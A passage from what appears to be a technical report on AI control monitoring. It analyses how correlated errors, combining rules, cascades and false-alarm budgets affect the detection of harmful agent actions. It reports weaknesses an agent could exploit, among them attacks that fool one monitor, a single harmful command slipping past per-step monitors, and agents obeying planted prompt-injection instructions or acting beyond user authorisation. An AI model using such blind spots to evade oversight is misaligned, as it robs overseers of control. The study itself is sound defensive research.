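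CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, and two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Independent models score 0.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

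Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to questions from a set of 8,707, without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The link between similarity and higher marks held for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor may therefore share errors with the agent it watches as well as with other monitors. This matters most when the agent causes harm through a mistake the monitor would also have made, rather than by knowingly breaking its instructions.

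### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Several studies from 2026 apply Clemen and Winkler's formula to panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had been labelled by 100 people, and a judge was wrong if it disagreed with the majority label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

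To test whether the judges made the same mistakes only because they found the same items hard, Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall from what independent judges would achieve, or about 14% with finer groups. But human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard, and some "errors" on contested items may be reasonable readings.

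In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared how older open-weight judges (models anyone can download and run) and frontier judges picked the better of two answers. Five open models, each with two prompts, gave ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4. Using frontier judges from different companies didn't help, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google.

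The frontier figure needs some caution because, when judges are wrong on only 8% of pairs, mistakes in the answer key can produce much of the correlation. If two judges erred independently on 4% of pairs and the key was wrong on another 4%, chosen at random, their measured error correlation would be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the result for the ten open judges, but those judges made far more errors of their own, so wrong labels mattered less.

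Frontier judges shared few errors with open judges (average correlation 0.07). This is encouraging for adding a weak monitor to a strong one, but the correlation is low partly because the open judges made about three times as many errors. Even if they had repeated every frontier error, the correlation could hardly have exceeded 0.5.

One also cannot put these figures directly into the formula for A and B, because they describe right and wrong verdicts, whereas ρ describes continuous scores within each class. Under the bell-curve assumptions, converting scores to yes-or-no verdicts lowers the correlation, so the underlying scores may be more correlated than the verdicts.

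Choosing a monitor from another model family sometimes reduces shared errors, but not always. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, the error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. Hossain and colleagues found a similar advantage for different families on one dataset and a small disadvantage on another. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge from Google and a large Qwen judge from Alibaba had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Model family is at best a hint of whether two models will make the same mistakes, so developers would have to measure shared errors on the kinds of harmful cases they worry about.

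### Several different monitors or one better one

The money for a second monitor could also go into improving the first. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (2026) concluded that variety among monitors improves detection more than extra computing power does. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) found that a monitor's skill matters more than its model family, and that low correlation alone doesn't predict how much a monitor will add.

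The formula is consistent with both findings, because the gain depends on B's quality as well as on ρ. A monitor that scores tasks at random has no correlation with A and adds nothing. In the company's case, adding an independent B helps as much as retraining A to detect 80% of harmful tasks, but at a correlation of 0.3 it helps no more than retraining A to detect 72%. If the company can get the same two-point improvement in A from better training data, it may not need to run B on 100,000 tasks.

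Studies disagree on whether a panel of judges outperforms its best member. In Kohli's study, the majority vote of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge won by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli notes that an earlier study in favour of panels compared them with the average judge, which is much easier to beat. But picking the best judge after seeing the results gives it an advantage that a developer choosing beforehand wouldn't have. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only 2.6 independent votes but still did better than each configuration alone.

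More independent evidence doesn't guarantee better decisions either, because its value also depends on how good the judges are. The ten open judges of Hossain and colleagues were equivalent to 3.75 independent votes on the 400 pairs, and their majority was right 60% of the time. The three frontier judges were equivalent to only 1.4, but their majority was right 93% of the time. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones doubled the number of independent votes and raised accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that of the three frontier judges. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three. The frontier judges had lost most of their lead on that dataset, so the weaker judges had more to add.

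The fact-checking study also found larger gains where errors differed more. It tested six arrangements in which a second stage's result replaced a single judge's verdict. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap in errors than chance, the arrangement with the least overlap (0.34) gained 10 percentage points, while the one with the most (0.65) gained 3. The study reports this only as an observation because the finding rests on six arrangements and two judges.

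A developer can also use a different model's knowledge without running it as a second monitor. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The strong models started at 75.1% accuracy. Their weak teachers, after training on the task, scored 4.1 points higher than that, and training on the teachers' labels raised the strong models' accuracy by 7.4 points. The strong models gained more when they and their teachers made different mistakes, though this link was much weaker after controlling for the gap in accuracy. By analogy, training A on B's judgments might help more than running B beside A in the pipeline, provided that A doesn't also learn B's errors.

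When a pipeline has only one monitor, however well trained, an attack has to fool only that monitor. AISI's optimised attacks got past one monitor in up to 23% of cases, and a second monitor would help only when the same attack didn't fool it too. Correlations from ordinary questions and answers can't establish how often one attack would fool both, because nobody wrote those answers to get past a judge. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the average correlation could even fall while the majority's decisions became less reliable. An agent that learned to fool all the CoT monitors but none of the probes could have the same effect.

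## Rules for combining monitors

A poor combining rule can waste what B adds, or even leave the pipeline worse than A alone. If A and B each give only a yes-or-no flag, every task falls into one of four patterns. With independent errors, the company's 100,000 tasks divide like this:

| Flag from A | Flag from B | Harmful tasks | Harmless tasks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 28 | 50 | 560 |
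| Yes | No | 42 | 949 | 44 |
| No | Yes | 12 | 4,945 | 2.4 |
| No | No | 18 | 93,956 | 0.19 |

The likelihood ratio of each pattern is the product of the two monitors' ratios, but only if their errors are independent. For example, two flags give a ratio of 70 × 8 = 560.

### Either monitor or both

If a flag from either monitor sets off an alarm, the pipeline detects 82% of harmful tasks, compared with 70% for A alone, but the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5.95%. Reviewers receive 6,026 alarms instead of 1,069, with about 412 extra false alarms for each of the 12 extra detections. Correlation between the monitors removes most of the extra detections but few of the extra false alarms. If B were only a noisy copy of A, the rule would find only one or two more harmful tasks and still add about 4,400 false alarms.

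If an alarm requires flags from both monitors, detection falls to 28% and the false-alarm rate to 0.05%. More than a third of the 78 alarms are correct, which reviewers would probably appreciate. But the company misses 42 harmful tasks that A flagged and B did not.

Adding a weak test to a strong one can produce more errors than using the strong test alone, whether people must pass either test or both. In *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, Daugman considers a strong identity test that wrongly accepts 1 impostor in 1,000 and wrongly rejects 1 genuine person in 1,000, and an independent weak test that makes both errors 1 time in 100. With 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine people, the strong test makes 200 errors. Accepting anyone who passes either test produces 1,100 errors, nearly all wrong acceptances. Requiring people to pass both also produces 1,100 errors, nearly all wrong rejections.

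Daugman's remedy is to change the weak test's threshold. For the "either" rule to reduce the total number of errors, the weak test would have to accept fewer than about 1 impostor in 1,000. (Daugman gives a limit of 2 in 1,000, but the note's own formulas lead to the stricter figure.)

Changing the thresholds helps A and B only a little. Suppose their scores follow the bell curves described earlier, their errors are independent, and the company holds the combined false-alarm rate at 1%. With the best thresholds, the "either" rule detects about 70% of harmful tasks, the same as A alone, because B's false alarms count toward the 1% limit and A must flag fewer tasks to make room for them. The "both" rule detects about 73% if the company loosens A until it flags 1.7% of harmless tasks and B until it flags about 59% of them. B then mostly clears tasks that look safe. The best weighted sum of the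 two full scores detects 80%, so turning each score into a yes or no before combining them loses most of what B could have added.

### Ranking the patterns

Suppose the company accepts a certain false-alarm rate and wants the highest detection rate it can get. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the general form of this problem in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). According to their result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the company should flag the patterns of results with the highest likelihood ratios first and work downwards until it reaches the accepted false-alarm rate. If it reaches that rate partway through a pattern, it should flag a random share of the tasks with that pattern.

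This works because the likelihood ratio measures how much detection the company gains for each false alarm. Tasks that only A flags add 44 percentage points of detection for each percentage point of false alarms, while tasks that only B flags add 2.4. If a rule flagged some of the B-only tasks and left out some of the A-only tasks, the company could swap the former for the latter and detect more harm with just as many false alarms.

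*Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, by Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, applies the lemma to yes-or-no classifiers. There are 16 rules for combining two such classifiers. If their errors are independent, the only rules that can be best, apart from flagging everything or nothing, are "both", the stronger classifier alone, and "either". These three rules correspond to stopping after the first, second or third row of the company's table.

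If reviewers have time for exactly the 1,069 tasks that A flags, a yes-or-no flag from B changes the order of the reviews but not which tasks are reviewed. The ranking puts the 78 tasks that both monitors flagged first and the 991 that only A flagged next, which are the same 1,069 tasks. B's flag would help if reviewers had less time. With 500 reviews, they would find about 46 harmful tasks by starting with those that both monitors flagged, compared with about 33 if they picked at random from A's alarms. With 2,000 reviews, B's flag would help them find only about two more harmful tasks.

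Using B's full score could change which tasks reviewers see, because a very high score from B can make up for a score from A just below the threshold. If the two scores are given the best weights and the monitors' errors are independent, the same 1,069 reviews would include about 80 harmful tasks instead of 70.

When errors are correlated, ranking cases by likelihood ratio can give counterintuitive results. In one example from Barreno and colleagues, the first classifier flags 70% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones, while the second flags 42.5% and 40%. The likelihood ratio is 3.75 if only the first classifier flags a case and 3.25 if both do, so the best strict rule flags a case only if the first classifier flags it and the second does not. In another example, the ratio is 5 if both classifiers flag a case, 2 if neither does, and below 1 if they disagree, so one of the best rules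 flags every case on which they agree. Rules that flag a case if either classifier does, if both do, or if a positively weighted sum is high enough cannot reproduce this.

More flexible rules can still use few features. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, built monitors from simple logical operations (and, or, not, exactly one of two) on yes-or-no features of a model's activations. Over 24 tasks, rules with 3.8 features on average were right 80.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a probe that used about 16,000 features. But the small rules had an advantage because they could use every layer of the model and every word of the text. With the same limited access as the large probe, their accuracy was 7.6 points lower.

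The ratios are also hard to estimate in practice. Barreno and colleagues suggest counting how often each pattern occurs in training data, but the number of patterns doubles with each added monitor, so ten monitors have 1,024. Even with two monitors, the most important pattern, in which both flag a task, is rare. A and B would both flag only about one of the 2,000 harmless tasks in a test set, so the company could easily get an estimate that is half or twice the true ratio of 560.

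### Averages and weighted sums

Averaging the scores avoids counting patterns and keeps more detail than a flag. But it gives A and B equal weight, although A is much better. If each score is measured in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the scores within each class, the average has a separation of

(d(A) + d(B)) / √(2(1 + ρ))

With a threshold that gives 1% false alarms, the average detects about 75% of harmful tasks if ρ is 0, but only about 55% if ρ is 0.5. In the second case, it misses 15 harmful tasks that A alone would have flagged. Averaging dilutes A's stronger signal with B's weaker one, and can make up for this only by cancelling noise that the two monitors don't share. In this example, the average does worse than A alone once ρ exceeds about 0.11, which is a low correlation for two monitors that read the same transcript.

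B's full score has an AUROC of about 0.84 under these assumptions. If it were below about 0.80, the plain average would detect less than A alone, even with independent errors.

A plain average also depends on the scale of each monitor's scores. Two language models may both give scores between 0 and 1, but one may use the whole range while the other stays near the middle. If B's scores vary twice as much as A's, a plain average gives B twice the weight of A, and detection falls to about 58% even if their errors are independent. Developers can prevent this by rescaling each monitor's scores to have the same spread on harmless tasks, but rescaling doesn't account for A being the better monitor.

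To weight independent monitors by evidence, the company can add the logarithms of their likelihood ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. A flag from A adds 4.2 to a task's total, and no flag subtracts 1.2. A flag from B adds 2.1, and no flag subtracts 0.5. The difference between a flag and no flag is therefore 5.4 for A but only about 2.5 for B, so B's flag can never move a task that A didn't flag above one that A flagged.

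For full scores, this method produces the weights calculated earlier for independent errors. If the errors are correlated, it counts shared evidence twice and gives B too much weight.

Equal weights are right when the monitors are equally good. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined a probe with a separate monitor built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The two were about equally good at detecting attempts to get dangerous information from a chatbot. Equal weights were close to the best, and the combination did much better than either monitor alone. Combining two separate language-model monitors brought a smaller gain, and their scores were more strongly correlated than those of the probe and the Haiku monitor. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, so the gains may look somewhat larger than they would on new data.

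### A cheap monitor first

The rules so far require running every monitor on every task. In a cascade, a cheap monitor screens every task and a more expensive one examines only some of them. In the simplest version, the pipeline clears whatever the first monitor doesn't flag, and the second monitor decides the rest. Both monitors must then flag a task to raise an alarm, so the cascade makes the same errors as the "both" rule.

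Suppose B is cheap to run and screens tasks for A. With the same loosened thresholds as before, B clears about 41% of harmless tasks, which A then skips, and the pipeline detects 73% of harmful tasks instead of 70%. If the company saves more by letting only 10% of harmless tasks through to A, detection falls to about 51%, even after the company loosens A's threshold to bring the false-alarm rate back to 1%.

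Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the same trade-off for a coding agent. Before the agent runs a risky command, a language model quickly decides whether to block it. If the decision is to block, the same model checks the command again, this time reasoning before it answers. On 10,000 real actions, this second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

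On the real cases, the likelihood ratio of a block rose from 11 to about 208. But the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode later blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands in a controlled study.

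The savings depend mostly on how many harmless cases reach the second monitor. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost as

total cost = cost of first monitor + f × cost of second monitor

where f is the share of harmless cases that the first monitor passes on. They leave out harmful cases because these are such a small part of real traffic. If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the second monitor and passes on 5% of harmless cases, the cascade costs 5.1% as much as running the second monitor on everything. In their tests on requests for help with biological weapons, cascades that began with a probe or a lightly retrained copy of the guarded model cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

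Some of these cascades did slightly better than the strong monitor alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which let the weak first stage remove more of the strong monitor's false alarms than of its correct ones. At strict first-stage thresholds, however, the cascade could do worse than its first stage alone, because it treated everything below the threshold as harmless, so harmful cases that scored below it never reached the strong monitor.

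### Keeping the first monitor's score

A cascade can also let the monitor that uses less compute decide the clear cases in both directions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a probe with two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between.

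The probe and the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had different weaknesses. On harmless security questions that resembled attack requests, the probe raised false alarms 6.7% of the time and Flash 14.1%. In conversations that became malicious over several turns, the probe missed 26% of cases and Flash 14%. Kramár and colleagues combined such rates into one error score in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash scored 2.04% and the probe 2.64%. A cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either, at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. Sending more cases to Flash raised the error. The error bars overlap for most of these settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

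Anthropic's production system keeps the probe's score even after the second monitor has run. The probe watches every exchange between a user and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku monitor. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the Haiku monitor. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three others:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures found in testing | Share of real queries refused |
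|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output monitors | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One monitor that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small monitor first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and larger monitor | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about 40 times less compute than the single monitor. Part of that saving comes from a newer, more efficient model for the larger monitor rather than the cascade, and that change had already cut compute by a factor of three. The evidence on detection is much weaker. The last system had the lowest rate of serious failures, but testers found only one, and a second would have made its rate slightly higher than the rates of the two systems above it in the table. It also refused more real queries than those two systems.

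Cascades save little if the first monitor is too weak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a cascade in which a small, fast model passed uncertain cases to a stronger judge. When the small model was close to guessing, it had to pass on 92% to 100% of items to keep the accuracy the researchers required. Other cascades in the guide gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen after the fact, because the second judge made mistakes on the same items as the first.

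### Choosing which cases to pass on

One way to combine two monitors is to use the second when the first is unsure. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, using probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They ranked all conversations by the probe's score, sent those nearest the middle to a language model, and averaged the two scores. This cascade typically matched a language model running alone while using a half to a third of the compute. It helped even when the language model was worse than the probe, but it never beat the strongest language model tested.

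A probe's uncertainty doesn't show whether the second monitor would do better, though. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine report on a wrist scan. The probe correctly scored it at 0.05, but that score was close enough to the middle of the ranking for McKenzie and colleagues' method to pass the case to the language model, which wrongly scored it at nearly 1. In another case, the probe was confident and wrong, so the method didn't pass the case to the language model, which would have corrected the error.

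Pona and colleagues instead measure the value of a second opinion on a case as

v = P₂(correct answer) − P₁(correct answer)

where P₁ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer and P₂ is the one that the second monitor gives. If v is negative, replacing the probe's score makes the result worse. Averaging the scores halves both the gain and the loss. Since nobody knows the correct answer in deployment, they trained another small probe to predict v and passed on only the cases where it predicted a large enough benefit.

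They tested this with a strong second monitor and with a weak one that was worse on average than the first probe in all four datasets. When at most 35% of cases were passed on, their method beat McKenzie and colleagues' by 4.0 AUROC points with the strong monitor and by 4.4 with the weak one. In every dataset, the new probe found cases on which the weak monitor was better on average than the first probe. It also stopped passing on cases at about 35%, even when the budget allowed more. Methods that had to use their whole budget and replaced the first probe's score each time they passed on a case ended up no better than the weak monitor alone.

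A weak monitor can therefore improve a pipeline that consults it only where it tends to be right. Learning where requires labelled cases that both monitors have scored. Pona and colleagues had 1,380 such cases for training, half of them high-stakes. A company where 0.1% of tasks are harmful would have to review about 690,000 of its own tasks to collect 690 harmful ones.

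## Rare events, thresholds and the false-alarm budget

When harm is rare, most alarms are false, even from a good monitor. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. They wrote that publications on psychological tests almost never gave base rates, so readers usually couldn't check whether a test met this standard.

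Meehl's *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956) gives the example of a sign that detects 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, in a clinic where 10% of patients are psychotic. Among 1,000 patients, the sign misses 15 of the 100 who are psychotic and wrongly flags 135 of the 900 who are not, a total of 150 errors. A psychologist who ignored the sign and called nobody psychotic would make only 100 errors.

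If P is the base rate and is below 50%, using a test reduces the number of errors only if

detection rate / false-alarm rate > (1 − P) / P

The left side is the likelihood ratio of a flag, and the right side is the odds that a case is harmless. In Meehl's clinic, the ratio is 5.7 and the odds are 9 to 1.

The same condition applies to improvements, with the changes in the two rates on the left side. Meehl imagines an improved index of schizophrenia that raises the detection rate among schizophrenic patients by 20 percentage points and the false-alarm rate among the others by 5. If a tenth of the patients are schizophrenic, the new index finds 20 more cases per 1,000 patients but adds 45 false alarms, so total errors rise.

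Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, shows a similar reversal with figures for a scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. At a base rate of 45%, a cut-off score of 90 classified 82% of people correctly, compared with 55% for assuming that nobody had the condition. At a base rate of 16%, the same cut-off was 74% accurate, while the assumption was 84% accurate. Raising the cut-off to 100 increased the scale's accuracy to 84%, which only matched the assumption.

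### The price of an extra detection

In the company's case, 0.1% of tasks are harmful, so the odds that a task is harmless are 999 to 1. If A's and B's errors are independent, the results for its 100,000 tasks are:

| Alarm rule | Harmful tasks detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | – | 100 |
| Both must flag | 28 | 50 | 36% | 122 |
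| A alone | 70 | 999 | 6.5% | 1,029 |
| Either may flag | 82 | 5,944 | 1.4% | 5,962 |

A task that A flags has a 6.5% chance of being harmful. It is easy to confuse this figure with A's 70% detection rate. Meehl and Rosen saw colleagues make this mistake, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*.

Vanderplas and Vanderplas, in *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, argue that such gross overprediction occurs only when predictions rely on a single sign. Their example is a three-variable rule that correctly identifies 70% of positive cases and 100% of negative ones, at the same base rate as the company's. Combining signs can make alarms more reliable. If the company added a third independent monitor as good as B and required all three to flag a task, about 82% of its alarms would be correct, but it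 would detect only 11 of the 100 harmful tasks.

The company would make the fewest total errors by running no monitor at all, but the total is a poor standard for oversight because it counts a needless review as equal to a missed attack. Meehl notes that anyone who can say how many errors of one kind they would accept to avoid one of the other can put that ratio into the condition.

The "either" rule brings about 412 false alarms for each detection it adds to A's. Its average of 72 false alarms per detection conceals this price because it includes the detections that A makes anyway. The general formula is

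extra false alarms per extra detection = ((1 − P) / P) × (rise in false-alarm rate / rise in detection rate)

Suppose a reviewer costs $100 an hour and needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm. Each extra detection then costs about $6,900 in wasted reviews. That is worth paying if the harmful tasks that B finds would typically destroy a customer database, but not if they would leave a few files in the wrong folder. If the company can stop the harm in only half of the cases it detects, the harm must cost twice as much, about $13,700, to justify the reviews. An alarm that automatically blocks the agent also costs a different amount from one that only triggers a review.

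The decision can depend more on these losses than on the monitor. In an example with invented losses, Vrieze considers whether to hospitalise a patient with a 1% risk of suicide. Hospitalisation has the lower expected loss only if a missed suicide counts more than 99 times as much as an unnecessary stay, so the example's two ratios, 2.25 and 1,000, lead to opposite decisions. Vrieze asks whose losses should count and how to measure them. A company faces the same questions when its agents can harm people outside it.

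Even if 412 false alarms per extra detection is acceptable, the company may be able to get the same number of detections with fewer false alarms. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, A alone would detect 82% of harmful tasks if the company lowered A's threshold until it flagged 2.6% of harmless ones. This adds about 1,640 false alarms, or 137 per extra detection. With as many false alarms as the "either" rule produces, A alone would detect 90%. Letting B raise alarms by itself therefore makes sense mainly for kinds of harm that A scores so low that a threshold low enough to catch them would produce too many false alarms.

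Using B only where harm is more common also reduces the number of false alarms per extra detection. If 1% of the tasks that involve administrator passwords are harmful, and the monitors have their usual error rates on those tasks, that number falls from 412 to 41.

### One budget for all monitors and steps

A false-alarm budget is the largest share of harmless cases that a company will allow to raise an alarm. Developers can easily exceed it by giving each monitor its own budget. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, describes seven detectors, each with its threshold set at a 10% false-alarm rate. Together they sent 47% of cases to review. Independent detectors would have sent 52%, so the overlap between their false alarms reduced the total only slightly. The benchmark instead applies the budget to the pipeline's combined score.

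False alarms also accumulate over the steps of a long task. If a monitor scores each step separately and any flagged step sets off an alarm, a harmless task avoids an alarm only if the monitor flags none of its steps. With a false-alarm rate of p per step and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a rate of 5% per step becomes 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty.

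Errors within a task are rarely independent. If the monitor reacts to something present throughout a task, such as an unusual file name, it may flag every step of a few tasks and no step of the others, and the false-alarm rate per task stays at 5%. If no task contains more than one false alarm, ten steps give a rate of 50%. With a false-alarm rate of p per step and n steps per task, the rate per task therefore lies between p and n × p.

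To keep A's false-alarm rate at 1% per task over 50 independent steps, the company would need a rate of about 0.02% per step. A harmful task with many suspicious steps also gives the monitor many chances to detect it. But an agent may need only one command to switch off an access control, so the monitor would have one chance to detect the harm and 49 chances to raise a false alarm.

Developers can avoid this problem by setting the threshold for whole tasks. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes CRC Monitor, a system by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues that scores a model's output at every step and stops it as soon as a score crosses the threshold. The researchers measured how often each threshold would stop a safe output at any step, added a margin for sampling error, and chose the threshold that caught the most unsafe outputs within the false-alarm limit.

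With a false-alarm limit of 20%, CRC Monitor detected about 80% of one model's incorrect mathematical solutions, on average after 35% of the reasoning. On a set of conversations designed to provoke harmful answers, it detected only 32%, on average after 26% of the conversation. A rival method that uses the whole history of scores detected 54%, but on average after 55% of the conversation. A 20% limit would also be far too loose for the company, which would get about 20,000 false alarms.

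### Why a 5% threshold needs 59 harmless cases

To choose a threshold, developers run the monitor on a calibration set, a sample of cases they know to be harmless. If they want at most 5% of harmless cases to raise an alarm, a threshold that 5% of the sample exceeds may be too low, because the sample may happen to contain unusually few high scores.

The safest choice within the sample is to set off an alarm only for scores above the highest one in it. This threshold is too low only if every sampled case came from the lower 95% of harmless scores. For m independent cases, the chance of that is 0.95 to the power of m, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. With 59 cases, developers can therefore be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%. In general, for a budget α and an accepted risk δ of exceeding it, they need

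m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, a false-alarm budget of 10% requires 29 cases, one of 1% requires 299, and one of 0.1% requires 2,995. Likewise, a rule that raises no false alarms in 300 cases could still have a false-alarm rate of almost 1%, which would mean 999 false alarms in the company's 100,000 tasks.

The minimum of 59 calibration cases does not guarantee any level of detection. A threshold set at the highest of 59 scores will, on average, flag only about 1.7% of harmless cases. That is a third of the 5% budget, so the monitor misses harmful cases that a looser threshold would detect. With more calibration cases, developers can set the threshold at a lower-ranked score and still be confident of staying within the budget. Gao used the second-highest score with 100 cases and the twelfth-highest with 372.

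The cases also have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten cases. The company has plenty of harmless tasks, but it has to check that the ones it uses are harmless. A random sample of 299 of its tasks would include at least one harmful task 26% of the time, and if a harmful task had the highest score, it would set the threshold.

Some monitors produce too few distinct scores to offer a useful threshold within the false-alarm budget. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a system that warns of failures while an agent is still working. In 25 of 48 runs with a 10% budget, it raised no alarm on any test task. Successful tasks had reached the highest risk level so often during calibration that raising alarms even at that level would have exceeded the budget. In one of the better runs, the system detected 84% of failures with 8.8% false alarms. Monitor B would have the same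 problem if it gave only a yes-or-no flag and the company's whole budget were 1%, since B flags 5% of harmless tasks.

### What activations add within a fixed budget

Gao tested whether reading a model's activations improves detection once false alarms are limited. The study compared a text-based monitor, a probe and a joint monitor that combined the two in four settings:

- **High-stakes inputs.** The monitors had to detect inputs in which a lot was at stake, using the dataset of McKenzie and colleagues. The text-based monitor relied on the words in the input.
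- **Refusals.** The monitors had to predict whether the small model Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, before it had written anything. The text-based monitor also used three forecasts from a larger language model, Qwen-14B.
- **Planted instructions.** In AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, an agent had just read a tool's output containing an instruction from an attacker. The monitors had to predict whether it would carry out the instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case.
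- **Web tasks.** In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operated customer-management software through a browser. The monitors had to predict, before each action, whether the task would fail.

Gao set each threshold to keep false alarms within 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and fixed it before measuring detection on the test cases. The detection rates were:

| Setting | Budget | Text | Activations | Joint |
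|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 5% | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| High-stakes inputs | 10% | 67% | 65% | 74% |
| Refusals | 5% | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Refusals | 10% | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Planted instructions | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Planted instructions | 10% | 58% | 53% | 58% |

The web tasks are missing because Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few for either budget. The monitors raised no alarms on those tasks, and Gao does not count their zero false-alarm rate as a success.

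On high-stakes inputs, adding activations to text raised detection by 26 percentage points at a 5% false-alarm budget (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). At a 10% budget, the gain was 8 points and the interval included zero. The larger gain warrants some caution because, with only 69 calibration cases, each monitor's 5% threshold had to be the highest harmless score and so depended on a single case. These thresholds were much stricter than planned, with false-alarm rates below 1%, and the confidence interval does not include the uncertainty in setting them.

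The gain on refusals was smaller, at 11 and 4 points, but more precisely measured. About a fifth of the test requests also appeared in the training data. On the 762 requests that did not, the gains were 8 and 3 points.

Activations didn't help detect when the agent obeyed planted instructions. With the 5% false-alarm budget, the joint monitor detected one of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the attacker at least once, and the text-based monitor detected two. With the 10% budget, the two monitors detected the same cases.

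Another probe in this setting, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 cases with the 5% budget and only four with the 10% budget. A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect nothing. If every harmful case scores above 92% of harmless cases and below the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless cases lies above every harmful one. In Gao's test, the AUROC also compared single attempts, whereas the threshold had to allow for the highest-scoring safe attempt in each case.

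How developers count retries can therefore change the result. When Gao recalculated using one attempt per case, the text-based monitor detected 36% of unsafe cases with the 5% budget, whereas it detected 5% with ten attempts. But the one-attempt calculation included only 14 unsafe cases, and the results varied widely depending on which attempt was used.

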